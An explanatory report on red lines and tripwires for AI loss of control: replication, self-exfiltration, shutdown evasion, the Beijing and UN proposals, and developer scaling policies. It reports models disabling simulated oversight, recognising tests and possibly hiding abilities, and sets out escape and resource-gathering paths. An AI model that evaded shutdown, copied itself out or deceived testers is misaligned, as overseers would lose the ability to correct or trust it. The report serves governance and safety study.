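# Red lines and tripwires for judging whether AI agents pose a catastrophic risk

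## Red lines, tripwires and the dispute they are meant to settle

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or other software. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to cut a company's cloud bill may log in, read the invoices, write and run a script, look at the result and try something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Every agent contains a trained model, which consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights and others keep them secret.

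When ordinary software misbehaves, people can correct it or switch it off. The worry about AI agents is that people could lose this ability, which is what "loss of control" means in plain terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.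 An agent that merely behaves erratically might meet this last definition but fall far short of the one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

That state is hypothetical, and nobody can safely test for it directly. Scientists, campaigners and AI developers have therefore named smaller, observable events that would show it is approaching. The main ones are an agent setting up copies of itself, copying its weights outside its developer's control, and stopping people from switching it off. People usually call these markers "red lines" or "tripwires".

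### What the two terms mean

A red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that people agree to forbid outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in 2025, divides red lines into limits on how people use AI, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and limits on how AI systems behave, such as an agent copying itself.

The meaning of "tripwire" has changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He divided the ways of keeping such a machine safe into methods that shape its goals and methods that limit what it can do. The limiting methods were boxing (confining the machine), incentives, stunting (holding its abilities down) and tripwires, which automatically detect and react to "containment failure or attempted transgression". The *Tripwire*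 entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety, keeps this older sense. It defines a tripwire as a device that detects signs that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that its goals are at odds with its makers' intentions, and shuts the system down.

An agent dangerous enough to set off a tripwire might also be able to disable it. John Danaher pointed out in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that this is why Bostrom wanted controls in place before a machine reached superintelligence. Even a tripwire that works only shuts the machine down, without making it safer to use. Katja Grace, in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, compared such methods to slowing down AI research, because they give people time to find a better solution.

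A tripwire now means an observation, fixed in advance, that is meant to trigger a set response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) made the tripwire part of an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. In one of his examples, the capability is talking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is that consumers cannot easily get that help. This kind of tripwire can be triggered even if the model has not misbehaved, and the response is not automatic, so people have to carry it out.

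Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to be worth its cost, which meant marking a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, if nobody acted. The six that met these tests concerned weapons, hacking, persuasion and the automation of AI research. None concerned replication, escape or shutdown evasion, and he listed evasion of oversight only among further possibilities.

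### Prohibition, trigger and evidence

Writers often don't distinguish red lines from tripwires. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have recommended commitments that take effect when a system shows "red-line capabilities". Casper and colleagues write that a risk threshold can serve as an early warning or as a red line. It is more useful to ask what people intend to do with an observation than which term they apply to it.

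Suppose an agent under test copies its weights to a rented server abroad. If a red line prohibits this, the agent has crossed it whether or not any harm follows, but someone still has to decide who is responsible and how the copying would be detected. Bengio and colleagues note that red lines are hard to agree on and to enforce. If the copying is a tripwire, it triggers whatever action the developer promised to take, perhaps halting the model's release. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still sign such a promise, since those who think the chance is tiny may expect never to have to keep it.

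The same event can also be treated as evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. How much it should change the mind of someone who thought catastrophe unlikely depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the copying was if the risk is large than if it is small. If everyone had expected agents to copy themselves by that date, the event would still cross the red line and set off the tripwire, but it should not change anyone's opinion about the risk.

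The uses support one another. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) pairs red lines, which set thresholds, with incident monitoring, which supplies the facts for refining and enforcing them. But a well-drawn prohibition or a prudent trigger may not be informative about the size of the risk, which is what people dispute.

### Three behaviours and the road to catastrophe

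Autonomous replication means that an agent sets up working copies of itself, and keeps them running, without human help. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete replica on other machines: the weights, the program around them and the software environment both run in. The weights matter most because an agent that copied only its program would still depend on its developer's servers, and the developer could cut it off.

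Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. Uuk and colleagues divide replication into self-exfiltration and adaptation, which means getting the copy to work in its new surroundings. Either behaviour can occur alone. An agent built on published weights does not need to steal them, because they are already public. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests a scenario in which an agent has to spread a heavy workload over a company's computers. Such an agent might start copies of itself that never leave the company's machines.

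Shutdown evasion means that an agent acts to prevent or delay its own shutdown. It requires no copy at all.

Several steps lie between a copy and a catastrophe. The copy has to keep running, so somebody or something has to pay for the machine, while the machine's owner and the developer have every reason to look for the copy. If copies multiply faster than people can find and delete them, no one can recall them all. Even then they do little harm beyond taking up computing power, so the next step is to acquire resources. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect escaped AI systems from public information, lists compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure as things such an agent might accumulate. Agents have earned money on a small scale. Casper and colleagues cite the projects Conway and Moltbook as showing that agents can pay for their own running through cryptocurrency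 transfers. The last step is to use those resources to cause some large harm while people are trying to prevent it.

Self-exfiltration starts at a different point on the same path. Stolen weights do nothing until they are run, but the developer can no longer rely on its surest remedy, stopping the model on its own servers. An agent that evades shutdown is still on a known machine, and the danger depends on what it was doing when people tried to stop it. Shutdown is the remedy for every other fault, so an agent that evades it can continue a harmful task or use the time to copy itself.

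Taken by itself, a confirmed case of each behaviour would establish the following.

| Step | Working copies | Weights copied out | Shutdown evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is able to do it | Yes, in that setting | Yes, in that setting | Yes, in that setting |
| It acts unasked | Only if nobody told it to | Only if nobody told it to | Only if nobody told it to |
| A copy runs beyond the developer's reach | Only if on outside machines | No, the copy may never run | No |
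| People cannot remove it | No | No | Only while the evasion lasts |
| It gathers money, labour or more computing power | Some computing power at most | No | No |
| It does large-scale harm | No | No | No |

Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would take several capabilities working in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Casper and colleagues therefore describe tests of replication and shutdown resistance as early evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control.

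### Ability, attempt and success

The second row of the table raises a separate matter, the difference between capability and propensity. A capability is what someone can do when made to try, and a propensity is what they tend to do unasked. A practical exam would show that a locksmith can open most of the front doors in her street, but not whether she lets herself into her neighbours' houses. A good reference from the neighbours would not show how well she picks locks.

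Tests and incidents involving AI agents can show a capability, an attempt or a success, and these need separating. If researchers instruct an agent to replicate and it does, they have shown a capability. If an agent starts to copy its weights without being asked and a safeguard blocks it, that attempt is a sign of propensity, but it doesn't prove that the agent could have escaped. A success means that the copy runs or that the shutdown fails. Only a success that nobody asked for is evidence of both capability and propensity, and even then only for the setting in which it happened.

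Experiments tend to blur these lines. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. The researchers had not told the models to disable anything, but they had supplied the goal and the urgency. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and may then hide an ability or behave better than they otherwise would. Casper and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an evaluation group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

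An agent's propensity matters less when a person intends the harm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes self-copying agents that someone releases on purpose, as criminals already do with computer worms, from agents that replicate on their own initiative, which face additional barriers. For a malicious release, the agent only needs to be capable of replicating. Opportunity also matters, because an agent with access to cloud computing accounts has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

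### The sceptics and the concerned

Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Each of these questions is a possible crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's view of whether AI agents pose a catastrophic risk.

Sceptics give AI catastrophe a very low probability. Some argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, likening the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The comparison suggests that work on making a machine safe is of little use until people know how to build it. A sceptic can also point to the empty cells in the table and add that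 society pushes back at every step. Karnofsky, who takes the risks seriously, grants this in the case of fraud, where early losses might lead banks to invest in detection before the damage grew too large. For a sceptic, good evidence of the risk would be an agent that, in ordinary use rather than a staged scenario, acts unasked, succeeds, and survives a serious effort to remove it. An escape that monitors catch within the hour would, if anything, support the sceptic's case, because the monitoring worked.

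The concerned give catastrophe a substantial probability, and their case rests more on an argument about goals than on any one incident. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any aim, so a capable agent has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Dung's version of the argument, summarised by Uuk and colleagues, has four premises: AI able to disempower humanity is feasible by 2100; competition will lead somebody to build it; aligning it is so hard that it will be misaligned; and a misaligned system would seek power because power serves most ends. Someone who accepts this reasoning will count even a clumsy attempt to seek power in a laboratory as good evidence, because it shows that part of what the argument predicts has appeared, and will care more about the trend than about today's level of skill. The concerned also reject the demand for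 a complete demonstration, because if loss of control is irreversible, the demonstration would itself be the catastrophe.

Both groups can cite a review by Uuk and colleagues, who rated 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They judged resistance to shutdown "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two studies of replication had conflicting results. No study rated well on whether its findings would carry over to real use, which supports the sceptics' low opinion of staged evidence. However, the labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. According to the review, the quality may stay low because responsible researchers may be unable to run fully realistic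 tests of the most dangerous behaviours. The search for studies ended in August 2025, and the systems tested date from the middle of that year or earlier.

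## What the 2024 scientists' statement and the 2025 global call would forbid

Chinese and Western scientists drew up a set of red lines for AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners known for their research on neural networks, as well as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the leading Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their proposal on the second day to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically.

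### The five Beijing lines

The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five lines and meant to add more at later meetings.

| Line | No AI system should... | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | An ability |
| Power seeking | take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | An action |
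| Weapons | substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mainly an effect on people's abilities |
| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | An ability |
| Deception | be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | An ability |

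To check for an ability, testers give the agent suitable tools, tell it to try and see whether it succeeds. One success crosses the line, even in a sandbox, a closed computer environment built for such tests. A failure is weaker evidence, because the agent might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. IDAIS dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

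Testing for an action is harder. A tester cannot order an agent to seek power, because that would only show that the agent follows orders. The tester has to set ordinary tasks and see whether the agent seeks power unprompted, and a clean record never rules the behaviour out. If an agent does nothing wrong in 300 trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day could commit up to 10,000 violations daily.

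The replication line covers "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies, so an agent that built its own successor would cross it without copying anything. The meaning of "able" is less clear. Suppose an agent can copy itself from a poorly secured server but not from a well-secured one. If the line concerns the model's skill, the agent has crossed it, and the developer can comply only by making the model less skilled. If it concerns the model together with its safeguards, the developer can comply by securing the server. Most developers would much prefer the second reading, but the signatories did not say which they meant.

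The line also has an exception for copying or improvement that has "explicit human approval and assistance". Because the exception requires both, an agent that needs people's permission but not their help is already over the line. This matters for tests in which researchers tell an agent to copy itself. They have approved the copying, but if the agent then does all the work, it has shown that it can copy itself without assistance. Withholding permission next time would not remove that ability unless a technical barrier, such as a key that only a person holds, prevented the copying.

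The red line on power seeking is hard to apply because of the word "unduly". An agent that is training a model might rent ten more servers because the job needs them, because it has misjudged the job, or to keep spare capacity for something else, and the invoices would look the same in each case. To call the rental undue, a tester needs a standard for how much the task required and some evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

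The deception line protects the tests for all the others. It applies to a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" to cross them, so a system could break it by hiding either a propensity or a capability. An agent that successfully deceives its testers looks the same as one that has passed. Evaluators can check whether their tests would catch such deception by giving a model a known ability, instructing it to hide that ability, and seeing whether a second team that hasn't been told about it can find it. If the second team regularly fails, a pass on the replication or cyberattack line is weak evidence. Agents that recognise tests are a borderline case, because evaluators who know that a model can tell when they are testing it, as Apollo Research did with Claude 4.6, may be left uncertain about the model without being misled.

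### What the global call asks for

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of 22 September 2025 had far more signatories but was far less specific. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though none of the three companies' chief executives signed. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

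The call itself contains no red lines. The campaign gives examples in its FAQ, but says there that it does not endorse any specific line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together.

One of the campaign's examples would prohibit people from developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign attributes this line to the consensus among Chinese and American scientists, but the wording differs from the Beijing text in three important ways. It drops the requirement for human "assistance", so permission alone is enough. It adds "significantly", which exempts small improvements without defining how large a significant one is. It also drops the clause about building new systems, so an agent that produced a better successor without changing its own weights might not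 count as improving itself.

Another example, the termination principle, would prohibit the development of systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society text of 2018. An agent would cross this line if people couldn't stop it, even if it didn't resist shutdown. Read literally, the principle might rule out any model whose weights the developer has published, since nobody could switch off every copy at once. It would also cover an agent that delays its shutdown, but a tester would need to know how much delay "immediately" allows. It might mean seconds for a program on one server, but cutting off an agent that runs a power grid that quickly could be more dangerous than shutting it down slowly.

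### Has AI research already crossed the self-improvement line?

AI developers now use their models to build the next ones, and this practice is a good test of how the red lines are worded. Before February 2025, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its production systems. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. By September the share had passed 90%, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

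Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development, which is more informative than a figure for code alone because code is only part of research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "led" means that Claude can do most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision.

Claude's weights do not change while it does this work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. The Beijing text avoids this problem by counting new systems, so the test is whether people still approve and assist, as they do for a whole new model. Business Standard reports that no AI system can yet design and build its own successor without significant human involvement, so on the most natural reading nobody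 has crossed the line.

An engineer might ask Claude for a single improvement to an AI system in a one-sentence prompt, leave it to do all the work, and later accept the result. The engineer has approved the improvement but hardly assisted with it, so a strict reader of the 2024 Beijing statement could say that Claude improved an AI system without human assistance. Under the 2025 global call's wording, the engineer has authorised the work, so it doesn't cross a red line.

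Human approval may also provide little oversight. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, says engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check the agents' work in time. He would judge oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. This is a better measure than the number of approvals, because a company could record a human approval for every change even if nobody understood the changes.

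Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to address this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Several of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings. The paper says that the criteria for meaningful human approval remained unclear, and it does not define approval. Following a two-day workshop with 20 participants, the group recommended that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do most of the work. They also recommended that developers not rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. Meeting these recommendations would take a company much more work than signing an approval, but an outsider would find it hard to verify that the company had done so.

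They also proposed two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's figures leave it unclear whether the company has passed this threshold. Business Standard describes an internal survey of 130 employees in which the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. If that estimate is right, giving up the agents would cut the company's output by three quarters, and it has passed the threshold. But Anthropic cautions that its productivity figures probably overstate the gain.

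METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a broader measure. According to Salvaggio, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the difference. Without AI, the pace would fall to 1.2, a 40% drop. Laying off half the staff might slow progress by more or less than 40%, because research also depends on computing power. On this measure, the company is therefore somewhere near the threshold.

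The second threshold is more demanding. Agents reach it when they can improve quickly, for example within a year, to capabilities that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. This sets a rough limit on "assistance", which the Beijing text does not do. But Clymer and colleagues called both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A company that passes one has no duty to do anything, so the thresholds are not yet tripwires in the report's terms.

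### The objection that the lines are too vague

Critics of the global call objected that it asked governments to enforce red lines that nobody had defined. They argued that a red line should mark a point that everyone can recognise, after which governments take drastic action. Replication has no obvious point like this, because agents improve gradually at the component tasks. Several of the campaign's examples read like general subjects for regulation, and signatories might later discover that they had supported very different policies.

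Defenders replied that the vagueness was deliberate. They said that naming particular lines would have lost signatures and that a badly worded line could do harm, so the wording was left to negotiators and technical experts. A threshold can also be arbitrary and still be useful, as long as people act on it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose a tolerable chance of catastrophe per year, and they could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower.

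This reply answers the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary, but it does not show that anyone could check whether a system has crossed the threshold. Aviation regulators can estimate the chance of a crash from long records of failures, but nobody has a comparable record for agents that escape. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the technical work that was meant to follow.

### What the follow-up work had produced by December 2026

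The Future Society, one of the two organisations that run the campaign, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London on 4 December 2025, at a meeting called the Athens Roundtable. Under the heading of loss of control they discussed three prohibitions, none of which had full consensus:

- agents may not update their own weights in real time without human control;
- advanced models may not have direct access to the hardware that hosts them, or use large financial or cloud-computing services;
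- models may not communicate with one another in hidden codes.

The first two prohibitions are easier to check than anything in the Beijing statement, because an inspector could look at how a company has configured its systems and which accounts an agent can use. They are also narrower. The participants named replication and shutdown avoidance as unacceptable risks, but neither is among the three prohibitions. A ban on real-time weight updates would not stop a company from using agents to write the code for next year's model. The participants said any limit would be contentious because AI systems already help to improve AI systems. They also expected governments and companies to invoke national security and argue that superficial human oversight was enough.

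Most of them preferred gradual steps, such as conditions in public procurement, to waiting for a treaty. The campaign itself hoped only that a UN scientific panel would describe verifiable red lines, that the outcome document of a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 would summarise them, and that governments would open negotiations or invite others to do so by the end of the year. Even if every step had succeeded, talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026, and the operational and enforced red lines in the call would not yet have existed.

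At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Two months later, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking states to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The next session of the Dialogue is due in May 2027.

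The proposal closest to a tripwire is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* lists 18 countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States or China. The proposal correctly ties a response to an observation, but it does not yet define the thresholds, and the response is a meeting. On the same day, the UN scientific panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

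At their 2026 meeting in London, the scientists behind the Beijing statement turned to more immediate dangers, concentrating on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

China and the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, have agreed on one of the campaign's example red lines. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both accepted that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes Xi's agreement. The agreement limits how people use AI but doesn't cover how agents behave.

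Xi and Donald Trump discussed guardrails for AI more than once in 2026. After their talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (both reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Neither government has said what would count as control, so the "human approval" problem that Clymer and colleagues raised remains unresolved.

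Governments are going to miss the end-of-2026 deadline. Another of the campaign's examples concerns autonomous weapons, and UN talks on them ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding limits, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (Arab News).

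The last event of 2026 on The Future Society's list is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December. The United States is unlikely to champion red lines. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that in September Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

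## The thresholds that AI developers and legislators have adopted

While governments were still discussing whether to define red lines, AI developers wrote their own thresholds. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Both promises were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

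### How an if-then commitment works

The early frameworks relied on the if-then commitments that Karnofsky describes, in which a dangerous capability obliges the developer to have safeguards ready or delay the model. His earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment works through an example involving weapons of mass destruction. The capability is advising a malicious person well enough that an attempt to make and release such a weapon would have a substantial chance of success. The safeguards must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. Because it could not store the finished model, the developer would probably have to stop training as the model came close to the threshold.

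It is hard to find out whether a model has the capability. In the most realistic test, amateurs would try to build a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody can allow. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that does well may still be far from able to. Developers therefore need a buffer, so they put the safeguards in place when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof.

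### Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire

In his 2024 essay, Karnofsky proposed five criteria:

- A model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if people could use it widely without special safeguards.
- The safeguards needed might be difficult, since a developer can simply adopt easy ones straight away.
- Without them, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, or both.
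- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

With two damage figures, a rare, huge disaster counts about as much as a likelier, smaller one. Karnofsky gives no percentages, but a 3% chance of losing $100 billion and a 30% chance of losing $10 billion both amount to an expected loss of $3 billion. For scale, he cites an estimate that NotPetya, malicious software that spread through companies' networks in 2017, did $10 billion in damage. Ideally, he would compare the damage that safeguards prevent with all their downsides, including the benefits people miss while waiting for a model.

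The fourth criterion refers to what Karnofsky calls a limit evaluation, the hardest test of a capability that people could in practice run within a year or so. For weapons, the model might guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, because conditions outside the laboratory are different. But no harder test would be available, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on it. Limit evaluations also help people design tests that are easier to run. If a model can't do something that the limit evaluation requires, it would fail that evaluation too, so nobody needs to run the limit evaluation.

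One of Karnofsky's six main tripwires is automated AI research. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress compared with 2022–2024. He includes this tripwire mainly because such a model could create a feedback loop. A leading team had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. This larger workforce could quickly produce models with all the other dangerous capabilities, before anyone had prepared safeguards. Training methods would also change quickly, which could raise the risk of models developing dangerous goals.

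He also thought automated AI research would give early warning. Developers want their models to be good at it, experiments give quick results, and the work needs little physical presence, so he expected models to master it before other kinds of research. He left some other capabilities off the list because one of the chosen tripwires would warn of them.

Replication is not one of the six, and the essay's main text does not discuss it, but the criteria suggest why it might not qualify. A copy that only takes up computing power does far less than $10 billion in damage, and people would start removing copies once they noticed them. An agent that could both replicate and hack at an expert level might do that much damage, but the hacking tripwires would already cover it. This argument is weaker if replication makes the other harms impossible to stop, because its damage then cannot be separated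 from theirs.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Both companies would have to pay for the safeguards that his tripwires trigger. The criteria that narrow the list, particularly the high damage figures, therefore deserve the closest scrutiny, although weighing costs against benefits is a normal way to choose safety rules.

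### What happened to the replication thresholds

All three companies included replication in their first frameworks. A Chinese framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, still lists replication separately.

| Framework | First wording | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs that a model can replicate call for stronger safeguards | 2024: a checkpoint that calls for more testing; 2026: no threshold names replication |
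| OpenAI | 2023: a model that can survive and replicate "in the wild", or copy out its own weights, is at the Critical level | 2025: a subject for research |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: a model that can gain resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware is at a critical level | 2025: no replication level; new levels for undermining human control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 2025: replication has an early-warning line and a red line | 2026: still a separate test |

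Between October 2024 and April 2025, the three Western companies stopped using replication as a trigger for predetermined safeguards. Automated AI research became the main threshold for autonomy at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is roughly what Karnofsky recommended. This threshold is harder for outsiders to check, because they need a company's private data to find out whether AI has doubled the pace of its research, whereas anyone with access to a model can test in a sandbox whether it can copy itself.

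### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy set out levels of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that Anthropic had chosen as early signs of replication. ASL-3 required strong measures against misuse and enough security to stop most thieves other than states from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's rough threshold for ASL-4 was an agent that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

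Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would get more testing but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. In the same update, Anthropic listed ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others. In one area, its tests could not establish the safety margin the policy called for, because nobody knew how to predict reliably what a somewhat larger model could do.

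Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write a case explaining the main risks from a model with bad goals and how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

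On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive had said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

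Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third, which is the closest to a loss-of-control threshold, covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Sabotage by such a system must plausibly be able to raise the odds of a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially. The most likely example is a model used inside an AI company, where it could interfere with the training of its successor. Such sabotage might include copying the model's own weights or evading shutdown, but neither would meet the threshold by itself.

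The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Models would reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also be reached if AI progress doubled in speed, provided that the doubling was plausibly due in large part to the automation of research and likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to reach it.

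Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In version 3.0, it used progress in 2018–2024 as the baseline. If progress without AI's help has sped up since then, the new comparison makes the threshold harder to reach.

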